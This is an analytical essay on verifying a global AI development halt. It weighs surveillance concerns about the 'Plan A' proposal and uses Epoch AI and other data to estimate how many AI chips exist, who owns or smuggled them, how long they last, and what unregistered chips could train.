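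How much privacy people kept would depend on details that are easy to change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, examines the plan's promise that AI companies won't store consumers' conversations. Under the plan's worldwide caps, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could run AI services with that guarantee, another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with no guarantee. If all three caps were reached, only one chip in a million would offer the full guarantee.

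The critique also points out that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop either country from leaving the deal, but none to ensure that either keeps its promise on privacy. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private AI use. A commenter doubted that the governments would choose that version. The commenter argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that gives it to the people carrying out the plan, and that those people would prefer the one that gives them power.

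A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog thought the trade was a bad one, because the reader found real-time monitoring of all computing by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence.

People disagree about whether a halt would involve more or less frightening surveillance. The Plan A author conceded that only Plan S, the near-total shutdown, could seriously claim to involve less. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It predicts that slowing AI progress tenfold through a research ban would take "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance, because the boundary between permitted and forbidden research would be unclear.

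The two views are partly about different rules. Inspectors can enforce a limit on large training runs by watching data centers, but to enforce a ban on research they would have to watch people and ideas. MIRI wants both rules, so its proposal faces the problem of policing research even if it handles large training runs well.

### Alexander's comparison with prescription drugs

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, thinks critics imagine something much worse than the rules in Plan A. In a July 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he compares Plan A's rules with US controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them must register and accept inspections. Pharmacies also record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult.

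Alexander says the drug controls cause plenty of trouble, including extra forms, arguments with pharmacists, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and he sees no sign that the controls have turned America into a police state. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for how annoying its regulations are. He admits that this is rough, and a chip expert he consulted said it would move from the 20th to the 95th. He expects the plan to affect prices by perhaps a few percent, an effect that would soon disappear because the price of computing power falls 30% a year.

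Governments have also begun to impose similar rules without much protest. Alexander says the Trump administration introduced several in January 2026 as part of its policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check who their customers are and certify that those customers keep the chips physically secure. An outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than the maker claims.

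These comparisons make regulating factories and large buyers look ordinary, but they are less helpful for chips already in use. Patients consume a controlled medicine within weeks, so the authorities mainly have to watch the supply, whereas a chip keeps working for years and a halt would also have to deal with every chip sold before the rules existed. The January 2026 rules set conditions on new sales abroad but not on American owners.

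Alexander also argues that people already live with a lot of surveillance. Banks see what their customers buy, and OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police months before he killed eight people in Canada. He can fairly call critics inconsistent if they accept this surveillance and object only to chip controls. But some of his readers object to existing surveillance too, and one replied that it is a bad thing and no reason to add more.

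### If home computers become powerful enough

Alexander replies that nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. He cites Plan A's estimate that training a single frontier model would require linking together about 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which even the Chinese government couldn't do in secret.

The same estimate is less reassuring under a halt, because a halt would ban training far below the frontier. A few dozen top gaming cards have the raw speed to reach MIRI's limit in about two years, although the slow links between them and their small memories would hold them back.

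Plan A accepts that its answer could stop being valid, and would consider limiting production of consumer hardware if production looked likely to reach about twice its present level. With twice as much hardware in use, a frontier run would need only 2.5% to 5% of it. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, which implies growth of around 8% a year. It could happen sooner if advanced AI sets off an economic boom.

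One option is cap and trade, which many governments already use for pollution. Governments would cap the amount of consumer computing power that manufacturers could produce each year and issue permits for it. Manufacturers could trade the permits, and customers would pay for them in the price of each device.

Nobody has estimated how much this would add to the price of a computer. Suppose that demand at the old price was 50% above the cap, and that sales fell in proportion as prices rose. The price of computing power would then have to rise by half, so a $2,000 gaming card would cost $3,000. The price of a basic phone would rise by much less, because it contains less computing power. Permits can become very expensive when demand is strong. *Plan A by AI 2040* also caps robots, and in its scenario, permits for them cost about $200,000 each in 2032.

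The other option is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments could also do both, capping ordinary chips but not redesigned ones. Alexander thinks redesign is more likely, with no tax or cap once the new chips are ready.

Redesigned chips might cost buyers less money but take away more of their control over their own machines. One reader of Astral Codex Ten said this was the part that really scared him, because he didn't want a manufacturer deciding what he could run. He already avoided Nvidia's cards because the company had limited cryptocurrency mining on them. Other readers asked what a "non-AI" chip could be, since a chip that can't multiply and add is useless for graphics too. Depending on the design, people who edit video or study proteins at home could also lose some of the speed they paid for.

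A gaming card's AI performance can be partly restricted. Nvidia cut the advertised AI speed of the RTX 5090 D by 29% compared with the RTX 5090, while keeping the same memory and number of graphics cores. But the card can still train models, and using 41% more cards would make up for the lost speed. A stronger restriction might limit how chips work together. The essay Keep the Future Human describes chips that can connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. Gamers would lose little, since most use a single card, but a hobbyist who wanted to link several would need permission.

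Neither option would affect the gaming cards that people already own. If governments restricted new cards, the old ones would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to train AI. Governments would then have to leave those cards alone or search people's homes for them, which Plan A's defenders say would never be necessary.

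## How many capable chips exist and who holds them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI accelerators equal in computing power to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's first count, announced in January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was lower, at 15 million. Most of the difference is because the first count stopped at around October 2025, and sales in the last quarter of the year added about 4 million.

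Sales have kept growing since then by about 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the period since 2024. An older estimate of 3.3-fold a year (range 2.7 to 4.1) is higher because it starts in 2022 and so includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold.

If the slower pace held through 2026, the total would have reached about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September and 53 million by the end of December. One later figure supports this extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. At the extrapolated pace, all makers together would have sold about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter, so TPUs would be a little over a fifth of sales, about the same as their share of the stock at the end of 2025.

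### Makers and generations

The table adds up quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with a later correction to the figure for Amazon's Trainium2. The counts start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, and end between September and December 2025, depending on the maker.

| Maker and generation | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million |
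| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 4.4 million | 4.4 million |
| Nvidia H20 (slower version for China) | 1.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.5 million | 6.4 million |
| Google TPU, fourth and fifth generations | 3.3 million | 0.8 million |
| Google TPU, sixth and seventh generations | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1.0 million | 0.2 million |
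| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 million | 0.7 million |
| **Total** | **19.6 million** | **17.3 million** |

Blackwell chips made up 13% of the chips but 37% of the computing power, after barely a year on sale. Google's fourth- and fifth-generation TPUs made up 17% of the chips and 5% of the computing power. A registry that listed nine out of ten chips could therefore miss more than a quarter of the computing power if the unlisted chips were all Blackwell, or almost none of it if they were all these older TPUs.

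Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. The other 4 to 8 million were with server assemblers, in transit or waiting for installation. Unplugged chips draw no power and give off no heat, so inspectors couldn't find them with electricity records or thermal images and would have to rely on sales and shipping records.

### How reliable the count is

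Chipmakers rarely publish sales by model, so Epoch AI works backward from revenue. Nvidia accounts for nearly two-thirds of the computing power in the table, and its estimate comes from a simple formula:

chips sold = revenue from AI processors × share from that model ÷ average price

Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in revenue from AI processors for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If four-fifths of that came from H100s and H200s at about $28,000 each, the company sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI's full model, which splits the revenue by quarter using Nvidia's remarks to investors, gives 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

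Nvidia has provided one good check on the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. That is close for an outside estimate, but the 500,000 Blackwells it missed would equal about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the chips AMD sold in the period.

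The evidence for other makers is thinner. Google's numbers are estimated from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what a TPU costs to build. Huawei's come from outside analysts, and Epoch AI warns against taking the error ranges on Huawei's numbers too literally. For a given chip in a given quarter, the estimate is usually uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Epoch AI has also made large corrections to its estimates. According to its *Changelog*, it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own figures. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, because it decided that Google had moved to newer models sooner than it had assumed.

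Each of those corrections changed the world total by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Plan A expects governments to miss no more than 1.5% of the world's chips, which was 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Public estimates are too rough to confirm that a registry met this standard. Governments could make much more accurate estimates with the chip makers' order books.

### What the count leaves out

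The largest gap in the count is older chips. The count starts in 2022, but Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020. If Nvidia sold A100s at the 2022 rate during the missing year and a half, it sold about 1.1 million more, with the combined computing power of about 360,000 H100s. The true number is probably lower, because sales were still growing. Including the V100s that came before the A100 would add many chips but little computing power.

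Epoch AI reasonably ignores these chips when it measures growth, since they would add less than 2% to the end-2025 total. They matter more for a halt, because by that rough estimate they alone could exceed the 300,000 that Plan A allows governments to miss, and they have had the longest time to change hands. The count also includes chips that have failed or been scrapped, so the errors partly offset each other.

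The count also leaves out smaller designers, including start-ups such as Cerebras, though it has added the Chinese maker Cambricon to its original five companies. It treats sales of Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-center card, as zero, and excludes chips that a maker has produced but not yet sold. None of these omissions is likely to change the total much. But a registry that used the same list of models would have no entry for the L40, even though a few hundred L40s would make a covered cluster under MIRI's draft treaty.

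### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, mostly in its own TPUs.

The table divides the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 among their owners. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

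| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through legal purchases or domestic production | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Buyers of chips smuggled to China | 0.7 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

This concentration would let a registry start quickly. Five companies, all subject to American law, could report 14 million H100-equivalents from their own records. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Adding the two Chinese rows in the table gives about the same Chinese share, which is reassuring because the two methods use different data.

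Most of the owners are not the companies whose models a halt is meant to stop. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably used more than 1 million, nearly all of them rented. Together with xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, they used less than half of the computing power running worldwide. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run freely downloadable models or do scientific work. Inspecting only the leading AI developers' clusters would therefore leave more than half of the computing power unchecked.

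Ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centers through joint ventures, that chips can serve as collateral for loans, and that Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again. Epoch AI informally assigns each chip to one company. A registry with legal force would have to name every owner, lender and renter. Otherwise, a lender could take possession of a cluster after a default without anyone updating the entry.

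### Smaller clouds, companies, universities and governments

The remaining 3.4 million H100-equivalents belong to a group that includes CoreWeave and other smaller clouds, ordinary companies, universities and national laboratories. Because this figure is a remainder, errors in the other estimates affect it. For example, until April 2026 Epoch AI counted about 1 million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips both in this group and under Oracle, according to its *Changelog*.

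Some of the larger clusters are publicly known. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026), published by an AI investment firm, lists Nvidia clusters by operator, using company announcements, filings and supercomputer rankings. These are some of the clusters it counted as operating in July 2026, except Mistral's, which it counted as being installed around then.

| Operator | Nvidia chips | Type of owner |
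|---|---|---|
| xAI (Colossus 1) | 200,000 | AI developer |
| CoreWeave | 42,000 | Cloud company |
| Voltage Park | 24,000 | Cloud company |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | National supercomputer |
| Mistral, France | 13,800 | AI developer |
| Deutsche Telekom | 10,000 | Telephone company |
| Naver, South Korea | 4,000 | Internet company |
| E2E Networks, India | 1,024 | Cloud company |

Lists like this cover a small share of the total. The index lists about 461,000 working Hopper chips, out of more than 4 million that Nvidia sold, and six operators held 88% of these. It lists 41,000 A100s, about 5% of those sold since 2022. Many of the missing chips are in hyperscalers' fleets that the companies don't itemize, so they may not be hidden. Older chips are also harder to trace in public records than newer ones.

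National supercomputers are the easiest to count because governments publish their exact size, while the sizes of private clusters are usually estimates. Announcements are also a poor guide to how many chips exist. For one type of Blackwell system, the index lists 1.66 million chips in planned clusters and about 100,000 in operation.

There is almost no public data on holdings of fewer than about 1,000 chips. No census counts the companies or universities that own a few dozen or a few hundred accelerators, although MIRI's rules would cover anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Some evidence comes from the black market, where one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

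Suppose that 5% of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or 170,000, are in clusters of about 100. Inspectors would then have to find about 1,700 clusters to account for less than 1% of the world's computing power. If the clusters averaged 30 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to find about 5,700.

### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

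The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of cases from indictments and news reports, in which prosecutors or journalists say that chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI adjusts this total up for unreported cases and down for allegations that may be false, which gives 530,000. The second is reporting on the Chinese black market, where multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each one handles gives 700,000.

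Both calculations depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, a range based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the documented total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Without those two cases, the total would be about 30,000.

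Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. In a 2025 CNAS working paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of the black market.

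Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Since this covers only one route, it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

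China's total computing power is uncertain for the same reason. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much work Chinese AI companies seem to be doing. A colleague's earlier count of the supply gave 2.7 million, and Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 2 million. The supply count is higher than Epoch AI's partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent through Western cloud services, and those chips would appear in other countries' registers.

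Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and dozens of dealers have advertised them openly, so Beijing could probably find many of the chips through the dealers if it wanted a complete register. But the United States couldn't use Nvidia's sales records to check whether China had declared them all. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is nearly 1.5% of the world total, so smuggled chips alone could use up most of Plan A's margin.

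### Gaming cards, consoles and Macs

Epoch AI's counts leave out gaming GPUs, which are far more numerous than accelerators. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024, most of them Nvidia's. In early 2024, Nvidia said more than 100 million PCs and workstations had one of its RTX cards, the line with dedicated AI circuits. That number is presumably higher now.

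Most of these cards are modest. A mid-range RTX 4060 has about 3% of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision. Cards with at least 24 GB of memory, such as the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090, are much rarer. In the monthly hardware survey by Steam, the largest PC games store, they have together made up between 1% and 2% of machines. Steam's last reported figure was 132 million monthly users, in 2021, which would mean 1.3 to 2.6 million such cards. Cards bought for AI work and never used for games would not appear in the survey.

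Researchers buy gaming GPUs for AI. Air Street Press projects that AI papers in 2026 will mention the RTX 4090 about 6,600 times, compared with 9,800 for the H100 and H200 together. Universities that own few accelerators may therefore have a fair amount of computing power that a registry of data-center chips would miss.

Game consoles and Apple's computers also have capable graphics processors. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s, and Microsoft has sold perhaps 30 million of the competing Xbox. Apple has sold over 100 million Macs with its own chips since 2020. The totals below are accurate only to within a factor of two or three. The second row also includes the top cards from the first.

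| Hardware | Number in use or sold | Speed of each, relative to an H100 at 16 bits | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards with 24 GB or more | 1.3 to 2.6 million | about 15% | 200,000 to 400,000 |
| All Nvidia RTX cards | over 100 million | about 3% | 3 million |
| PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles | about 110 million | about 2% | 2 million |
| Macs with Apple chips | over 100 million | about 0.5% | 500,000 |

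Together, these consumer machines have perhaps a quarter of the raw speed of the accelerators sold by the end of 2025, spread over several hundred million machines. Slow links and small memories would keep most of them from contributing to a large training run. People planning a halt would most need to consider the top gaming cards, which are relatively few, about as many as the accelerators Plan A allows governments to miss.

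### What the missing chips could train

To test any registry, one can calculate how much training the chips it missed could do. Missing 1.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents leaves 300,000. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilization, they could perform:

300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates as of 2025 is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The missing chips could complete a run of that size every seven weeks. The same 1.5% of the 53 million H100-equivalents extrapolated for the end of 2026 would be nearly 800,000, enough to complete one every 18 days.

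| World total (H100-equivalents) | Share missed | Chips missed (H100-equivalents) | FLOP per year | Time for a run the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.5% | 300,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 7 weeks |
| 20 million | 0.1% | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 53 million | 1.5% | 800,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 18 days |
| 53 million | 0.1% | 53,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 9 months |

The hyperscalers and xAI hold about 74% of the chips. If they declared everything, authorities could reach 98.5% of the end-2025 total by finding only 94% of the rest. To leave too few chips for even one Grok 4-sized training run in a year, authorities would have to find more than 99% of the rest, including those in China.

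The calculation assumes that someone could use all the missing chips to train one model. If thousands of owners each had about 100 chips, any one of them would need about 400 years for a training run as large as Grok 4's. A government could gather the chips more easily. If China collected the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, and connected them well enough to reach 40% utilization, it could finish such a run in about three weeks.

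## How long the chips remain usable

Unregistered chips eventually break. If most fail within five years, they are a problem only early in a halt, but if most still work after 20 years, a covert project could keep using them through several changes of government.

Estimates of a chip's life range from three years to more than nine, partly because people mean different things by "life". A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Its economic life ends when running it is no longer profitable, often because a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity. Its physical life ends when it stops working and nobody can repair it.

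### The dispute over depreciation

An H100 that cost $30,000 adds $5,000 a year to a company's expenses if the company assumes it will last six years, and $10,000 if it assumes three. Assuming a longer life therefore raises profits in the short run. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. Feeley (2026) reports in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* that the change reduced the company's depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion.

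The investor Michael Burry thinks the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. He expects the largest of them to understate depreciation by about $176 billion over the three years to 2028, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and says software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference in Berlin in October 2026 that chips last eight years or more, not the four that people used to assume, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Nvidia*, 2026). Huang sells the chips, so his claim is not strong evidence.

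Rajgopal points out that old chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong. Burry could therefore be right about profits without hidden chips becoming any less dangerous during a halt. DSHR's Blog (2025) gives a parallel from Bitcoin mining, where companies wrote off their machines over five years although newer models made them uncompetitive after about 16 months. The older machines had not necessarily broken when they became uncompetitive.

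### When a working chip stops paying

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke compares Nvidia's A100 with the newer B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power but does five times as much work. A data center that can't get more electricity would therefore get 2.5 times as much computing from B100s, and might throw out A100s that still work.

Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, and Microsoft's Azure retired its V100s a year earlier. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) says that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Researchers are also using these chips less. Air Street Press projects that mentions of the V100 and P100 in AI papers will fall by about a third in 2026, while mentions of the A100 stay level.

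Renting out A100s is still profitable. Amazon launched A100 rentals at $4.10 an hour per chip in 2020, and by September 2026 the chip rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour, including $0.05 for electricity, according to Zeoli. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

A halt on new chips would lengthen the economic life of existing ones, because nothing better would replace them. Shortages have already had a milder effect like this. Prices for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before. Rents might fall at first under a halt, since nobody could legally rent chips for large training runs. But owners would have little reason to scrap a chip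 that earned more than its running costs.

A covert project can ignore profit. About 5,000 A100s could repeat GPT-4's training computation in a year at 40% utilization. At Zeoli's prices, their electricity would cost $2.2 million and total running costs would be about $18 million. A government that wanted the model would be unlikely to give up over that cost. Since it couldn't legally buy better chips, it would keep using the old ones until they physically failed.

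### How chips and servers fail

Memory is one of the weak points. Error-correcting circuits can repair one wrong bit in a piece of data, but they can only detect a double-bit error, in which two bits are wrong. A100s and H100s have up to 512 spare rows of memory, and after a restart the chip uses a spare row in place of a faulty one. A chip that keeps developing faults can run out of spares.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined Delta, an American university supercomputer, and found one uncorrectable memory error for every 10 years of running an H100 and one for every 32 years of running an A100. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which probably explains most of the difference. The H100's built-in defenses limited the damage from 92% of these errors, but the job that was running was usually lost.

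Heat damages the connections around the chip. The processor and the circuit board beneath it expand and shrink by different amounts as they warm and cool, and over thousands of cycles this can crack the solder joints between them. Contacts can also come loose, which disconnects the GPU from the rest of the computer.

The transistors and wiring wear more slowly. Electric charge trapped in the transistors' insulating layers makes the transistors switch more slowly, while current gradually shifts metal atoms along the thinnest wires until some break. High temperatures and voltages speed up both processes. Designers leave a margin for this wear, but the newest chips haven't been in use long enough for anyone to see how long it lasts.

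Fans, pumps and power supplies often fail before the chips they support. Abrupt swings in the electricity demand of AI computing also damage power equipment outside the building. Fortune (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, several of whom said that cranks on small gas engines had broken off at data centers. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks. Such a failure stops a training run but usually leaves the chips intact.

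Owners can easily replace fans, cables and power supplies. A specialist workshop can often replace parts on a circuit board or redo a solder joint. Broken transistors cannot be repaired, and replacing the high-bandwidth memory inside an H100's package is impractical outside a factory. A server can therefore outlast several of its parts, but if an H100's processor or its memory fails, the owner has to replace both.

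Storing a chip without power stops most of this wear, because no current flows and the chip doesn't repeatedly heat up and cool down. Moisture can still corrode metal, some components on the board age slowly, and the memory that holds the startup software can lose its contents after many years. Failure rates from working data centers are therefore a poor guide to how long stored chips last. Stored chips could still be usable long after similar chips in constant use had worn out, which is another weakness of switching off suspicious chips instead of destroying them.

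### What the failure records show

The most widely quoted figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions. The table combines Meta's main categories of interruption with the smaller GPU categories that 3DTested lists.

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
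| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| On-chip memory | 19 |
| GPU processor | 17 |
| Undetected wrong results | 6 |
| GPU temperature sensor | 6 |
| Everything else | 62 |

The top two causes account for 220 interruptions, or about 9 a year for every 100 chips, and all six GPU causes account for 268, or about 11. Zeoli notes that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not dead chips, and most memory errors need only a restart. Many people nonetheless quote the rate of 9 per 100 as a 9% annual failure rate.

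Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a still higher rate of one H100 failure per 50,000 hours, or 17.5% a year. Dividing Meta's total running hours by all 419 interruptions gives almost exactly the same figure, so the rate seems to include software bugs and network faults. Including them is reasonable for estimating how often a training run will stop, but the resulting rate greatly overstates how often chips fail permanently.

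Over 895 days, Cui and colleagues counted 14,821 serious errors on 448 A100s in Delta, but the operators replaced only four of the chips, all because they wouldn't start. Over 146 days, 608 H100s in Delta had 1,821 errors, and the operators replaced two, both because of memory faults. Zeoli calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s.

These rates are much better evidence of permanent loss than Meta's log, but they are based on only six broken chips. With only two replacements among the H100s, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also less busy than those in a large training run. On average, the A100s were in use 51% of the time and the H100s 41%. The H100s were nearly new, so the study couldn't show what happens as they age.

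The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) covers 19,319 of its GPUs. The first failure was a double-bit error in 3,093 of them, and another 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the computer. About 78% had neither fault. If the faults were spread over six years, the rate was about 4% a year. According to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both faults can lead to replacement, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

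Cooling made a large difference on Titan. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and GPUs at the top failed sooner. By Goedecke's reading of the survival data, over 95% of GPUs in the bottom section lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of the best-placed GPUs in that section were still working, compared with somewhat over 60% of the worst-placed. That is a loss of less than 2% a year for the best-placed and up to 8% for the worst.

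Titan is an imperfect guide to newer machines. Its older and newer batches of GPUs differed enough that *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyzes only the older batch to avoid bias. Titan's successor, Summit, seems to have done better. Oak Ridge ran about 27,700 V100s on Summit for five and a half years at more than 80% utilization, and Zeoli reports that only 0.4% ever had a double-bit error. That figure excludes every other kind of failure, but memory faults were the most common kind on Titan.

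Cloud companies have said that their older chips are still in use, but they haven't released the data behind these statements. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* reports that Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said TPUs seven and eight years old were still running at 100% utilization. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. These statements show that chips can last at least six to eight years, but not how many failed during that time.

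BGR also repeats a claim that chips in constant use last only one to three years. Goedecke traced it to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google architect, apparently from a paid interview for investors. The architect gave an opinion, without failure data, and experience with Titan, Summit and the A100 is evidence against the claim.

There is less evidence on gaming GPUs. BGR says they last up to eight years with regular care but cites no study. Most gaming GPUs spend far fewer hours under load than data-center chips, and Goedecke notes that cards once used to mine cryptocurrency seem to keep working for years. It would be unwise to assume that gaming cards wear out sooner than accelerators.

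### How many chips would survive a long halt

If the same proportion of chips fails each year, the share still working is:

share remaining = (1 − annual loss) ^ years

The table applies this to four rates of permanent loss. The lowest is close to Delta's rate for H100s. The 3% rate is at the top of Delta's plausible range and a little below Titan's rate of serious faults. The 9% rate comes from counting every interruption from the two main GPU causes in Meta's log as a dead chip, and the 20% rate is deliberately severe.

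| Permanent loss per year | Half have failed after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 86 years | 92% | 85% | 79% |
| 3% | 23 years | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 9% | 7 years | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 3 years | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

The top row is almost certainly too optimistic over 30 years. Electronics usually fail often when new, because of manufacturing defects, then less often for some years, and then more often as parts wear out. Titan's worst-placed GPUs in the bottom section also failed more often as they aged. If they lost no more than 5% in the first three years, as that section did overall, they lost up to 14% a year in the next three. A chip population that lost 5% in its first three years and 14% a year after that would be down to about 7% of its original size after 20 years.

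Epoch AI used a different curve when it estimated Nvidia's installed computing power in early 2025. It assumed chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so nearly all would fail within a decade. It chose five years as a midpoint between about three years, from an earlier Titan study, and about nine, from Meta's log. Epoch AI says both figures are lower bounds, because many of the failures weren't permanent.

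The assumed average lifetime made little difference to Epoch AI's total of about 4 million H100-equivalents. Assuming three years reduced the total by about a quarter, and assuming nine left it roughly the same. Computing power was more than doubling every year, so most chips were too young to have failed. Under a halt, the chips would all age together, so an error in the assumed lifetime would matter much more.

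For planning a halt, a loss of around 3% of chips a year seems a reasonable middle estimate for the first decade, and the rate is likely to be higher after that. Nobody has run a large group of modern AI chips for 20 years, so any estimate beyond the first decade is extrapolation.

### What wear would do to a covert project

A registry that missed 1.5% of the chips at the end of 2025 would leave 300,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. After 20 years, about 163,000 would be left at a 3% annual loss, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in three months. At a 9% loss, 45,000 would be left, and the run would take most of a year. At 20%, about 3,500 would be left, too few to finish the run before they all failed. Even 3,500 could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, in just over a week. Better algorithms could also make up for much of the loss of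 chips.

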